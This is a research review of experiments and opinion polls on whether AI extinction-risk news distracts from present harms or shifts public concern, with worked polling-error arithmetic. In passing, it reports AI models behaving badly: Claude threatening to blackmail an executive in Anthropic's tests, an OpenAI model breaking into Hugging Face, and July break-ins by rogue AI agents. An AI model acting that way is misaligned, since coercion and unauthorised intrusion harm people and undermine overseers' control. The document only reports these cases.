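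Many people made parts of this argument in 2023. *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't...* (2023), an essay whose author works in AI governance, collects statements from nine of them. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, warned that playing down existing harms "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention." *Big bang, low bar* responds to an editorial in the journal Nature that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." Only one statement in the 2023 essay explained how the distraction was supposed to happen. In it, four researchers writing in the magazine Noema said that people and institutions have finite attention.

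Attention is finite, but as the essay points out, this doesn't settle whether extinction stories distract people from AI's other dangers. The stories might take attention from subjects unrelated to AI. They might also make people more alert to AI's other dangers, as a report of a plane crash might make a passenger worry about turbulence.

### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the distraction argument in three studies with 10,800 different people. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples for ideology and gender. The first study, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

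Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, about either AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The fourth read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, they rated "capability", meaning how likely AI was to cause or be capable of causing each problem. Hoes and Gilardi realized that this question might mix how likely an outcome is with how much it would matter, so in the second study they asked separately about likelihood within ten years and impact if the outcome occurred. The third study used all three measures.

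The table gives the effect of reading the catastrophe headlines. The distraction argument predicts negative numbers in the rows for immediate risks.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks, capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Existential risks, capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks, capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
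| Immediate risks, capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Immediate risks, capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Immediate risks, capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks, likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Immediate risks, likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks, impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.01 | 0.051 |
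| Immediate risks, impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, meaning they published them before collecting the data. With 69 tests, about three or four p-values would fall below the usual 0.05 threshold by luck alone, and the adjusted values correct for that.

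Six of the seven estimates for immediate risks are positive, so if anything the catastrophe headlines made people slightly more concerned about present harms. The exception comes from the second study, in which people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower. This result is the paper's best evidence that catastrophe headlines distract people from present harms, though after adjustment it just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the third study, more people answered the same question and their ratings rose slightly. The p-value implies a confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in the second study is unlikely. Unlike in the third study, half the participants in the second were British, and each participant rated one statement of each kind instead of all of them.

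Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. This was true even of those who had just read about catastrophe.

The study's main results rest on separate ratings of each risk, which is a weakness because the distraction argument is about attention. Someone who rates every danger 9 out of 10 may still have time to write to a legislator about only one of them. Participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate ones, though human extinction would surely be worse than biased hiring software, so they probably weren't comparing the two. Hoes and Gilardi did have people rank outcomes in the first two studies, which is closer to what the argument is about.

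The comparison with people who read no headlines is also generous to catastrophe stories, because it leaves out what readers miss when an editor runs an extinction story in place of one about biased software. To measure that loss, researchers would compare people who read about catastrophe with people who read about present harms.

Hoes used more careful wording than the paper's title. She said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems."

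### Distraction among institutions and funders

Buolamwini's warning was about money and legislators, and survey participants control neither. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, where they read the Zurich experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but not in institutions, funding or regulation. A foundation has a fixed budget and a legislature has a fixed number of days in session, so both face a trade-off that a person filling in a survey does not.

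The evidence here is weaker because researchers can't randomly assign foundations to read about extinction. The 2023 essay looked at what happened after existential risk became prominent that spring. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as more extreme dangers. Britain's AI Safety Summit the following month fits the distraction argument better, since three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The essay described this as some evidence of crowding out, but added that an international summit would naturally choose dangers that cross borders.

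Grant records suggest, however, that funding for work on AI's present harms grew after extinction was in the news. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, which is almost four times as much per year. Ten American philanthropies then promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. But foundations can take months to approve a grant, so Ford may have decided before extinction was in the news. The League might have received more without competition from concerns about extinction.

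The author also analyzed Google searches. When interest in existential risk was one standard deviation higher, interest in copyright was 0.3 standard deviations lower and interest in the Algorithmic Justice League was 0.3 higher. Most other effects were indistinguishable from zero. The analysis assumes that only general interest in AI affected both kinds of search, which the author admits is false.

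*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) assessed each premise of the distraction argument, which holds that talk of extinction draws attention away from immediate concerns. It called the argument "largely unsupported" because attention to those concerns had held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, used to make the distraction argument. When Hoes and Gilardi's paper came out, he praised it and said he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished the worry about individual opinions, which the paper had tested, from a worry about the coalitions of advocates who influence policy. He thought events had gone against the second worry too. He said that since the 2023 executive order, AI safety and AI ethics campaigners had often benefited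 from each other's efforts, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

This evidence is a good reason to doubt that the two camps compete for a fixed supply of political attention, but it isn't proof. Campaigners on present harms could have gained from the alliance and still have gained more without it. Most of the evidence also comes from 2023, when extinction was in the news far less than in September 2026.

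Whether people see coverage as a distraction, like whether they see it as alarmist, probably depends on how dangerous they think AI is. The essay concludes that both sides would do better to argue about how large the risks are.

### Longer texts and expert readers

For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave Americans without a computing background several pages to read, a stronger treatment than headlines. They mainly wanted to know whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that models "think" and "make decisions", makes a difference. They edited neutral articles about language models and recommendation systems into versions with and without such language, and assigned the versions to readers at random.

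The wording made almost no difference. The researchers asked about 13 outcomes, including who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether AI will replace doctors and whether people could lose control of it. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favored no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other.

To check whether reading could change anyone's mind, the researchers gave another group a "Doomsday" packet. It contained unedited excerpts from an academic overview of catastrophic AI risks, the 2023 New York Times article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of tests in which its model Claude threatened to blackmail an executive. The results cover 97 people who passed a reading test.

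After reading the packet, these 97 people viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The first change had a Bayes factor of 147,324, meaning the answers were that many times more probable if opinions had shifted than if they hadn't. A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence for a shift, not its size, so even a modest shift can have a very large one.

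The result for safety testing is less certain because the researchers asked different questions about it before and after the reading. If the later questions tended to get more pessimistic answers, confidence would seem to fall even among people who had read nothing. The result for AI's effect on society is more convincing because they asked the same question both times. The evidence was inconclusive on loss of human control, a main theme of the packet.

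The Doomsday result also comes from comparing the same people before and after they read the packet, although the researchers had randomly assigned them to it. Comparing their change with that of people who read the neutral articles would have made better use of the random assignment.

Together, the two parts of the experiment suggest that a story's content matters more than its choice of verbs. A related experiment on factory robots is consistent with this. In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026) randomly assigned 1,150 people in Germany to read a short positive or negative news article about the robots. The articles changed how participants rated the robots' risks, benefits and overall value. But one of the positive articles reported that robots reduce accidents, so readers got different information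 as well as a different frame.

Experts may be harder to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning. Each read one of four texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings, one each by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED article that did not mention existential risk or human-level AI. Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated."

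Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the four texts had similar effects. Field suggests that the experts' worldviews were too settled for a short passage to shift. A simpler explanation is the small sample. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the survey could have detected only a large effect. About 90 percent of the experts Field emailed never responded, and those who did may have had firmer opinions than the rest.

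The oldest of these studies come from the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that wants more people to know about the danger from AI. In early 2023, Alexia Georgiadis studied how Americans and Dutch people responded to media items about AI and extinction. The Observatory described this work in *Paper Summary*. A follow-up, *AI X-risk in the News*, had participants rate the risk from 0 to 10 before and after reading an article or watching a video. It compared the two formats and also looked at the item's length and trust in the source.

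The Existential Risk Observatory measures awareness by asking people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century, and counting anyone who names AI, robots or computers as aware. This works well in an ordinary poll, because the question doesn't suggest an answer, but badly right after a video about AI and extinction, when viewers could name AI simply because they just heard about it.

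### An evening at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections, including that models trained on human writing might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience answered the same survey before and after the event.

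*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. Respondents were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

The rise in the median overstates the change. People chose from seven ranges, which the researchers represent by their midpoints, so the median rose 20 points when it moved from the 40–60 range to the 60–80 range. A few people changing their answers can cause a jump of that size. The mean rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 gave a higher answer the second time and 6 gave a lower one.

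| Prior familiarity with the topic | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers moved most, which makes sense, since they were hearing the arguments for the first time. The fall among experts comes from two people.

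Kestin and Soares calculate that the pattern of shifts is 3,734 times more likely under their best-fitting model than if people had been equally likely to raise or lower their answers. That rules out random changes of mind, but it doesn't show that the arguments caused the rise. After an hour with a speaker who thinks AI will kill everyone, some people may give a higher number because they feel it is expected, even in an anonymous poll. Those who found the talk unconvincing may also have been less likely to fill in the second survey. About 180 people attended and 129 answered the first survey, but 40 of the 129 are missing from the matched results.

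The audience was also unusual. They had chosen to attend an evening talk on a book with an alarming title, and their median estimate was already 50 percent before Soares spoke. The median answer to a similar question in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5 percent. People who attend such a talk are probably more open to its message than people who don't, so the same talk might have a smaller effect on a general audience. The effect might also be larger, because more of a general audience would be new to the subject.

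A ticket lottery would have provided a control group. If more people had wanted to attend than the room could hold, the organizers could have drawn names and sent the survey to both winners and losers a week later. The losers would have been just as interested in the subject, so any difference between the groups would come from the event. The result still might not apply to people who never wanted a ticket.

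### From the survey to the living room

These studies don't show whether the effects last. Hou and colleagues' participants took 38 minutes on average to finish, and the Harvard audience answered on the same evening, so a rise of a quarter of a point might have faded by the next morning. Researchers could test this by contacting the same participants again after a month, but that would cost more and some participants would drop out.

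Participants in the text experiments also read only one side. By contrast, ABC's viewers in September 2026 heard the companies' call for a slowdown and Trump's dismissal of it in the same broadcast. Kestin raised objections with Soares, but Soares was there to answer them. An experiment closer to the ABC broadcast would give some people the warning, some the rebuttal and some both.

Hou and colleagues also paid participants $16.50 each and excluded anyone who failed the reading test. At home, many of these people would have skipped the story. A study could let half its participants choose between an AI story and a sports story and randomly assign the other half to one of the two. Researchers could then see whether the AI story affects people who would have picked sports, whom a newspaper rarely reaches.

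### Worry and support for a policy

More worry doesn't necessarily mean more support for regulation. The clearest example comes from Engagious, a consultancy that tests political messages. Its *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) says that in an earlier round of its research, people supported six AI policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting and an emergency "kill switch". If people who aren't worried already support these policies, frightening them can't add much support.

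Worry about AI and support for regulating it may also depend on different parts of a message. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an Oxford master's dissertation that tested different emotional appeals on 1,200 Americans. Fear and a credible message mattered most for how dangerous people thought AI was. Persuading people that regulation would work seemed even more important for their support for it. Much of the September coverage had plenty of fear but little to persuade readers that regulation would work, which is close to Linehan's complaint. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes another experiment and attributes rises in concern to how vivid a story was, but a vivid story about a disaster need not mention any remedy.

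In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people to see what gets them to act, and existential risk performed worst of all the themes. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and can't see their own place in a story about the whole species. These explanations are plausible, but we can't tell from a ranking of messages which of them is right. Several of the researchers work for organizations that design public campaigns, so they have a professional interest in the results, though no obvious interest in existential risk ranking last.

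Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies social movements, ran the largest test of this kind. In its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it planned experiments with about 1,600 people for Britain and the United States. The trial it ran in Britain in March 2026 had 3,467 adult participants, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology entrepreneur. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers scored each harm by how willing people then were to act.

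| Harm | Score for willingness to act |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial recorded some behavior as well as stated intentions. The scores rank the harms but don't show how many extra signatures each one produced. According to the essay, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. The lab could randomly assign texts but not anger, so people already inclined to act may have been angrier.

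Transformer reported that, in research by the same lab, autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, but environmental damage ranked highest for willingness to act.

PauseAI drew only about 300 people to its London march, while a petition against one data center in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. The entrepreneur thinks this confirms the survey's result, but signing a petition takes much less time than marching, and the people in that town had a particular building to stop. A fairer test would be to ask similar people to sign similar petitions, one about a local data center and the other about extinction.

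## Opinion polls before and after periods of heavy coverage

In experiments, people who have just read about AI catastrophe often report slightly more worry than people who haven't. If news coverage has the same effect on a whole country, polls after a wave of warnings should show more worry than polls before it. The comparison works only if a pollster words the question the same way both times. Many of the polls that made headlines in September 2026 had no earlier results to compare with, so they show how worried Americans were but not whether the coverage had made them more worried.

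### One question since 2023

The longest series of polls on AI and extinction comes from the polling company YouGov, which asks Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth." It begins with YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), a poll of 20,810 adults taken soon after the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause. YouGov asked again that November, and YouGov (2025) gives two later results. The late 2024 figure comes from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* and is probably also YouGov's, since the wording matches and YouGov was polling Americans about AI that December.

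| Date | People surveyed | Very or somewhat concerned | Best-known warnings since the previous reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 | 20,810 | 46% | Pause letter, shortly before the first reading |
| November 20, 2023 | 1,989 | 43% | Hinton's resignation; extinction statement |
| November 27–December 3, 2024 | 1,110 | 36% | "Right to warn" letter |
| March 2025 | Not stated | 37% | None |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 1,112 | 43% | None |

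Public concern about AI did not track researchers' warnings. It was no higher in November 2023 than in April 2023, although Geoffrey Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement had made headlines in between. It was lower at the end of 2024, then rose six points in the spring of 2025, when none of the best-known warnings appeared.

The polls are too far apart to rule out a short-lived effect. If the coverage of May 2023 frightened people for six weeks, their fear would have faded before the November poll. The first poll may also include some alarm caused by the pause letter, but YouGov had no earlier figure to compare it with.

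Similar questions can't fill the gaps. YouGov has also asked whether "a technology" will end the human race, and 41 percent were concerned, slightly fewer than the 43 percent who were concerned about AI in June 2025. Anyone who fears that AI will end the human race should also fear that a technology will, so the figure should have been at least as high. Opinion may have changed between the two polls, but it is just as likely that "AI" brings a particular danger to mind and "a technology" doesn't.

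The share of Americans who told Gallup and Bentley University that AI does more harm than good followed a similar pattern, falling from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025 and then rising to 39 percent in 2026 (Gallup, 2026). Gallup's question doesn't mention extinction, but the two series together suggest Americans were becoming more negative about AI well before the September warnings.

The British figures are rather more consistent with the idea that coverage matters. When YouGov asked Britons in 2016 to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, only 5 percent included robots or AI. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reports a sudden ten-point rise after six years of tracking, and links it to the headlines about extinction. But ChatGPT had also come out a few months earlier and millions of people had tried it, so respondents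 may have been reacting to the product as much as to the headlines.

National averages can also hide changes within one group. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 percent of American liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023. In the latest poll, taken around the start of September 2026, possibly before Jacob Coxon's resignation, 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives were concerned.

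This divergence is hard to explain if people simply become afraid of extinction after reading about it. In Allaham and colleagues' count, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones, yet conservatives' concern didn't rise. The count stopped in October 2024 and didn't measure what anyone read, so it can't settle the question. Party politics is a plausible alternative explanation. President Trump has promoted AI development and played down its dangers, which may have made liberals more suspicious of the technology.

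### How large a change has to be

Two polls will differ slightly by chance. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania publishes enough detail to work out how much difference to expect. It surveyed 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July.

Pollsters weight their samples, counting some people's answers more than others' so that the whole resembles the population. Weighting makes a sample less precise, and the design effect measures by how much. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts it at 1.68 for the first survey, so 1,325 people provide about as much information as a smaller sample that needed no weighting:

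1,325 / 1.68 ≈ 789 people

For an answer that about half the public gives, the standard error of one survey is then:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 789) ≈ 0.0178, or 1.78 percentage points

Both surveys have an error of this size. The standard error of the difference between them is:

√(1.78² + 1.78²) ≈ 2.52 points

Chance alone will produce a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors only 5 percent of the time, so a change has to exceed:

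1.96 × 2.52 ≈ 4.9 points

Opposition to new data centers "in your area" rose from 48.9 to 60.6 percent between the two surveys. That increase is more than twice the threshold, so it almost certainly reflects a real change. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over ten years fell from 41.9 to 39.5 percent, which could easily be due to chance.

This test is a little too strict for the Annenberg surveys, because 1,241 people took part in both. Comparing the same people's answers removes some of the chance variation in who was sampled. The Annenberg Public Policy Center did this as a check and found that opposition to data centers rose 12.5 points (confidence interval 9.0 to 16.1). The change in the negative outlook was still indistinguishable from zero.

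The same arithmetic makes YouGov's six-point rise in 2025 look less certain. The June survey had a margin of error of about four points. If March's was similar, the margin for the difference is √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points. The rise barely exceeds that, and rounding could account for the excess. The ten-point fall between April 2023 and December 2024 is much less likely to be sampling error.

Besides sampling error, polls can have biases that a larger sample won't correct. An online panel, for example, may attract people who are unusually comfortable with technology. If the bias stays about the same in both polls, it distorts the change between them less than it distorts either result.

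### September 2026

The two Annenberg surveys provide a useful baseline for opinion before the September warnings. The attack on Sam Altman's home came between them, yet Americans' general outlook on AI hardly moved. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI also changed little, from 65.4 to 67.9 percent. Annenberg finished interviewing on July 19, probably just before OpenAI disclosed that its model had broken into Hugging Face. A ten-point rise in the negative outlook in a later survey would stand out clearly against this baseline. Annenberg didn't ask about extinction, so the baseline covers only broader views of AI.

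Two Quinnipiac University polls come closest to a proper before-and-after test of the September coverage. The first, in March, found that 55 percent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, put the figure at 53 percent. With a design effect like Annenberg's, each poll would have needed about 8,000 people to distinguish a two-point change from chance. Quinnipiac sensibly concluded that opinion had changed little, despite three weeks in which network anchors had talked about the end of humanity.

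That is real evidence against a large, general decline in opinion of AI, but it doesn't rule out a rise in fear of extinction. Someone can expect AI to be helpful at work next year and still think it might eventually kill everyone. In the same September poll, 73 percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but Quinnipiac gave no earlier figure for this question.

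YouGov found more change in opinion. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a September 18–21 poll for The Economist, reports that Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to call AI's risks very serious. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also reports growing concern in Britain after the warnings. Perceptions of AI's risks may therefore have changed while expectations about its everyday usefulness didn't, possibly because the public took the September stories to be about future machines rather than the chatbots it already used.

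| Poll | Dates | Question | Result | Earlier reading reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First for Politico | September 13–15 | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate | None |
| Economist/YouGov | September 18–21 | How serious AI's risks are | Very serious: 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents, 29% of Republicans | Concern rising quickly |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released September 30 | More harm or more good in daily life | 53% more harm | 55% in March |
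| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released September 30 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% concerned | None |
| AP-NORC | Released October 8 | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast | None |

Coverage of Politico's poll shows how easily a single reading can be reported as a change in opinion. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that the London firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online, and 17 percent thought it "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity. Another 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. The technology site Futurism covered the poll under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). But Public First didn't ask whether anyone was terrified, and people who call a risk moderate may well not be. Without them, the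 total falls to 37 percent, which is not a majority. The word "now" also implies that Americans used to be calmer, but the poll had no earlier reading for comparison.

The poll's margin of error, 2.2 points, is probably too small. The formula gives that figure for 2,064 people if weighting does not reduce precision. With Annenberg's design effect, the margin would be 2.8 points.

### Comparisons that don't work

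Polls by different organizations on whether AI is moving too fast should not be combined to show a trend. In January 2026, a Fox News poll found that 59 percent of voters thought AI was moving too quickly, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). YouGov (2026) put the figure at 71 percent in a poll of May 9–11. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported on the October survey by AP-NORC, a research center run by the news agency and the University of Chicago's NORC.

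Comparing these figures is unsound because each of the three pollsters asked a different question of a different sample. Only 2 percent in the YouGov poll thought AI was moving too slowly, compared with 8 percent in AP-NORC's, which suggests that the polls differed in more than their dates. Read as a trend, the figures would mean that alarm rose by twelve points in the spring and then fell by seven during the heaviest coverage of AI danger to date. A campaigner could cite the rise to show that the public was waking up, and a company lobbyist could cite the fall to show that the warnings had backfired.

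Support for stopping AI development varies even more with the answers a poll offers. Politico's poll offered two, pausing development because AI was already "good enough" or continuing it for its benefits, and 48 percent chose the pause. Quinnipiac offered four, including slowing down. In that poll, 30 percent wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. PauseAI could reasonably cite Politico's result, and its opponents could cite Quinnipiac's. The 18-point gap between the two polls need not reflect a change in opinion, because many people who would accept a pause presumably prefer a slowdown.

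### Concern when a pollster asks

Telling a pollster you are "very concerned" about AI takes no effort, and people can do it without having thought about AI before being asked. Such prompted worry is not the same as salience, so a finding that 73 percent of people are concerned about survival is weak evidence of whether the news has put AI on the public's agenda.

Fewer people point to AI as a threat to human survival when a poll limits how many threats they can choose. In June 2025, 43 percent of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race. Seven weeks later, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 people to pick up to three of the likeliest causes of human extinction. Sixteen percent picked robots or AI, compared with 55 percent for nuclear war and 34 percent for climate change. When Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization, surveyed 2,444 American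 adults in April 2023, 4 percent named AI as the single most likely cause.

The format of the question can change which party looks more worried. In the August 2025 poll, which limited people to three choices, 18 percent of Republicans and 12 percent of Democrats chose AI. But 56 percent of Democrats chose climate change, compared with 12 percent of Republicans. A Democrat who was quite worried about AI might have run out of choices.

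People also weigh the risk of extinction against problems they face every week. In a July survey published by the news company Puck (2026), American voters picked the most important and second most important issues facing the country.

| Issue | First choice | First or second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of living | 29% | 45% |
| Political corruption | 17% | 30% |
| Jobs and the economy | 9% | 22% |
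| Crime | 3% | 8% |
| Environment and climate change | 2% | 6% |
| Artificial intelligence | 2% | 4% |

The online magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. About a quarter thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. Many of the voters who thought extinction likely must therefore have ranked other issues higher. They seem more likely to have been agreeing with an alarming idea they rarely think about, or to have seen nothing a politician could do, than to have considered both answers carefully.

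Issue lists probably understate AI's importance somewhat. Someone who fears losing a job to AI may choose "jobs and the economy", and someone angry about a data center's effect on electricity prices may choose the cost of living. AI also has plenty of room to rise from its low position. In March 2026, the polling firm Blue Rose Research ranked it thirtieth of 40 issues among voters but found it gaining importance faster than any other.

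In a discussion of The Argument's poll, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make AI matter more to voters. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, compared AI with abortion. Before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, polls showed that the decision would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. By that reasoning, the July ranking is a poor guide to what voters would do after a disaster.

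Repeating one of these rankings before and after the September coverage would have been an excellent test of agenda-setting, but no pollster seems to have done so. AP-NORC asked in October how important several AI policies were, and about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, and most also put a high value on limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. Respondents could rate everything as important, so the answers don't show which policies they would give up.

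### Other reasons for concern to rise

Fear of job loss is the most obvious explanation for public worry about AI other than extinction stories. Pew Research Center (2026) found in late June that young adults were increasingly wary of AI and worried that it would take jobs, and the Gallup survey also found more Americans expecting AI to reduce employment. Both came before the September warnings. In the AP-NORC story, a truck driver in Minnesota named job loss as his main concern and then brought up "Terminator." If a pollster had asked him only about human extinction, his answer might have reflected some of his anxiety about self-driving trucks.

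But worry about job losses doesn't explain every increase in concern about AI. Between August 2024 and June 2025, the share of employed Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell from 48 to 31 percent, according to YouGov. In the last few months of that period, concern about extinction rose, and the share of people who thought AI's effects on society would be negative rose from 34 percent in December to 47 percent in June.

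The clearest change in the Annenberg surveys is in opinion about data centers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) mentions protests in dozens of states and pauses on permits for large projects in New York and Texas. Local coverage of those protests may well have helped turn people against data centers, but so may higher electricity bills or learning that a company wanted to build one nearby. People became much more hostile to data centers without becoming more pessimistic about AI itself, so campaigners who want a pause on frontier AI can't assume that anger over a data center will turn into support for one.

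The effect of the July break-ins by AI models is harder to separate from that of the warnings, because the break-ins happened after Annenberg's baseline and before all the September polls. Quinnipiac's announcement of its results begins with recent warnings about rogue AI agents, so the pollster treated the incidents and the warnings as one story. Even perfectly matched polls from July and September would not have been enough to separate the two effects. A poll from late August would have helped, because by then the public had heard about the break-ins but not about Coxon.

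More people have also used AI since 2023, which could make their opinions of it more or less favorable. In a 2023 YouGov survey, 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. Annenberg's figures from summer 2026 show the opposite pattern, with 29 percent of heavy users expecting AI to be bad for the country, compared with 54 percent of non-users.

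The polls' questions differ, which may account for some of the reversal. The users also differ. In early 2023, someone who often used AI was probably an enthusiast who followed the debate about its dangers, whereas by 2026 many people used it because their employers expected them to. Neither poll shows that using AI changes people's opinions of it, since people who dislike it can avoid it.

### Do people who hear more about AI worry more?

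National averages can't show whether the people who saw the coverage were the ones who became worried, so researchers need to know what each person saw. Annenberg asked its participants how much they had heard, read or seen about AI, and compared the answers with their views. People who used AI more had a less negative outlook, even after the researchers accounted for party, age, education and several other characteristics. The amount people had heard about AI made no clear difference to their outlook once the researchers also accounted for how much they used it.

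In the late 2024 survey, 49 percent of Americans who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about it ending the human race, compared with 36 percent of Americans overall. But people who are already worried may read more about AI, and some of those who claim to know a great deal about it don't.

Annenberg's measure covers advertisements, conversations and office training sessions as well as news, so it can't distinguish a viewer who watched David Muir introduce a story about extinction from one who saw a commercial for a chatbot. By summer 2026, 76 percent of people said they had heard at least a moderate amount, which left many of them little room to report hearing more.

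People also answer the question inconsistently. Among those Annenberg interviewed twice, the correlation between their first and second answers was only 0.56. Some of them really had heard more or less by the summer, but others must have been guessing. Errors of this kind make a relationship look weaker than it is. Suppose the true correlation between hearing about AI and worrying about it is 0.30, and the inconsistency comes entirely from error. Even with a perfect measure of worry, a researcher would expect to find a correlation of only:

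0.30 × √0.56 ≈ 0.22

So the lack of a clear link in the Annenberg data is weak evidence that coverage has no effect. Participants' answers about how often they used AI were only somewhat more consistent, with a correlation of 0.66, yet use still predicted their outlook. Measurement error therefore probably doesn't fully explain the lack of a link with coverage.

Researchers could avoid relying on memory by asking volunteers to let software record which articles they open and which programs they watch, or by finding a survey that happened to be in progress on September 8, 2026. If the pollster had contacted people in random order, those who answered on September 7 would be a fair comparison for those who answered on September 10. The comparison would cover only the first days of the story, before the companies' leaders and the president joined in.

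## What studies of other movements show about coverage and protest tactics

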